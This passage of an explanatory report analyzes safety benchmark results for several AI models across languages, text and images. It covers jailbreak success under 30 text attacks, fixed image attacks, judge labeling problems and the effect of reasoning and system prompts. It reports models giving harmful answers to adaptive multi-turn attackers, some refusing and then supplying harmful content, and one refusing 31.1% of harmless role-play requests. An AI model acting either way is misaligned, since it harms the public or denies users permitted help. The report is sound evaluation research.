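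Qwen3-VL scored only 45% on BBQ, one of the five text tests, which is a multiple-choice test of social bias and involves no harmful requests. Without BBQ, the model's text average would be 89.0%, and its image average would go from three points above the text average to almost six points below it. Ma and colleagues also removed the easier prompts from three of the text tests but not from the image tests, which makes text look harder by comparison.

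The text and image attacks differed even more. For text, the team used 30 methods, including some that hold a long conversation and adapt to the model's replies. For images, it used fixed collections of attacks that other researchers had prepared, because making new adversarial images for each model was too slow and unstable. GPT-5.2's 97.2% therefore shows that it resists known image attacks, but not how it would fare against someone designing new images to defeat it.

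Comparisons within the image tests are more informative. The models did worst on harmful memes, where the share of safe responses ranged from 55.4% for Grok to 88.7% for GPT-5.2. The range was much higher, 87.4% to 98.2%, when a harmless picture and harmless text could together lead to an unsafe answer. That test had only 167 prompts, but it suggests that these models can often understand what a picture and a sentence mean together. They may have more trouble with insults that depend on cultural knowledge.

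The study's multilingual score measures how accurately each model judges other people's prompts and answers in 18 languages, not whether its own answers are safe. Grok's score appears to be wrong in the summary. It is listed as 45.97%, the same as Grok's regulatory compliance score, but the four averages in the detailed results imply about 62%. The summary also ranks Doubao fifth out of five with 51.75%, which makes sense only if Grok scored higher.

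To measure the safety gap between text and images properly, testers would need to give one model the same requests as typed text and as images, as OpenAI did with text and speech for GPT-4o. They would also need to include harmless counterparts in both forms, so that a model couldn't close the gap just by refusing more images.

### Ordinary requests and determined attacks

A model that rarely gives harmful answers to ordinary requests may still give them to someone who keeps trying. Ma and colleagues tried 30 text attacks on each of 100 harmful requests. GPT-5.2 resisted all 30 attacks on only 6 of the requests, and none of the other four models did better. Fixed templates, such as asking the model to play a character, usually failed, but attacks that adapted over several turns still worked against all five models.

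These figures come from attackers with 30 methods to choose from, so they overstate the risk from any single attempt. The share of safe responses under attack is also uncertain. The judge labeled 80.8% of GPT-5.2's responses as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so it labeled at least 26.5% as both refusals and unsafe. Some models refuse and then provide the harmful content, but an overlap this large may also mean that the judge marked some refusals unsafe because they repeated the harmful request.

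A language gap can reappear when an attack disguises a request, even if it is absent from plain requests. In the Stanford study, Grok models were less safe in English than in any other language, including Chinese. But under one attack, which Ma and colleagues picked out as an extreme case, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe responses 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese. Those figures don't describe Grok's usual behaviour in Chinese.

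The jailbreak wording that Neuwinger and colleagues added had a similar effect on some open models. Apertus 1.5 answered 1.8% of localized requests harmfully in their plain form, compared with 24.6% in a matched test with the jailbreak wording. Llama's rate rose from 2.6% to 10.3%. Qwen3.5 stayed below 0.1%, but it also refused 31.1% of harmless requests with the same wording, so it would refuse some users who frame an innocent question as role-play.

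### Why no single repair can take the credit

Even where attack success has clearly fallen, outsiders can't tell which fix was responsible. Anthropic describes the training data for Fable 5.1 as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It then trained the model to follow its constitution, a document describing the values it wants Claude to have. The description omits how many safety examples were in Hindi and how many contained images.

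Other changes could lower the same rates. A model that reads Swahili better may recognize more harmful requests without new safety data. Reasoning before answering may also help. Among the Grok models in the Stanford study, attack success without reasoning was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. With reasoning it was 10.0% and 6.8%, so the gap between the languages shrank from 16.6 points to 3.2. This is strong evidence that the reasoning and non-reasoning models differ, but xAI may also have trained them differently.

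Instructions and filters around the model can also change the result. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message) includes safety guidance. The same model can therefore have different attack success rates without further training. Filters had little effect on the Grok results, since xAI's service blocked fewer than 1% of requests in each of the four languages that Zhang and colleagues audited.

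It is harder to rule out that a model has already seen the test prompts. MultiJail and XSafety have been public since 2023, so a developer could have trained on their prompts, or on the English collections they draw from, without intending to improve safety in every language. The model might then do well on those prompts and still fail on new ones.

Isolating the effect of a fix requires comparing two versions of a model that differ only in that fix, as the MSafeTemp training runs did for small open models. Only developers can make this comparison for closed models. They could publish attack success and over-refusal rates by language and modality before and after adding new safety data, and then again with the classifiers switched on. Testing the model and the finished product separately, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, would at least show whether an improvement came from the model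 or from the safeguards around it.
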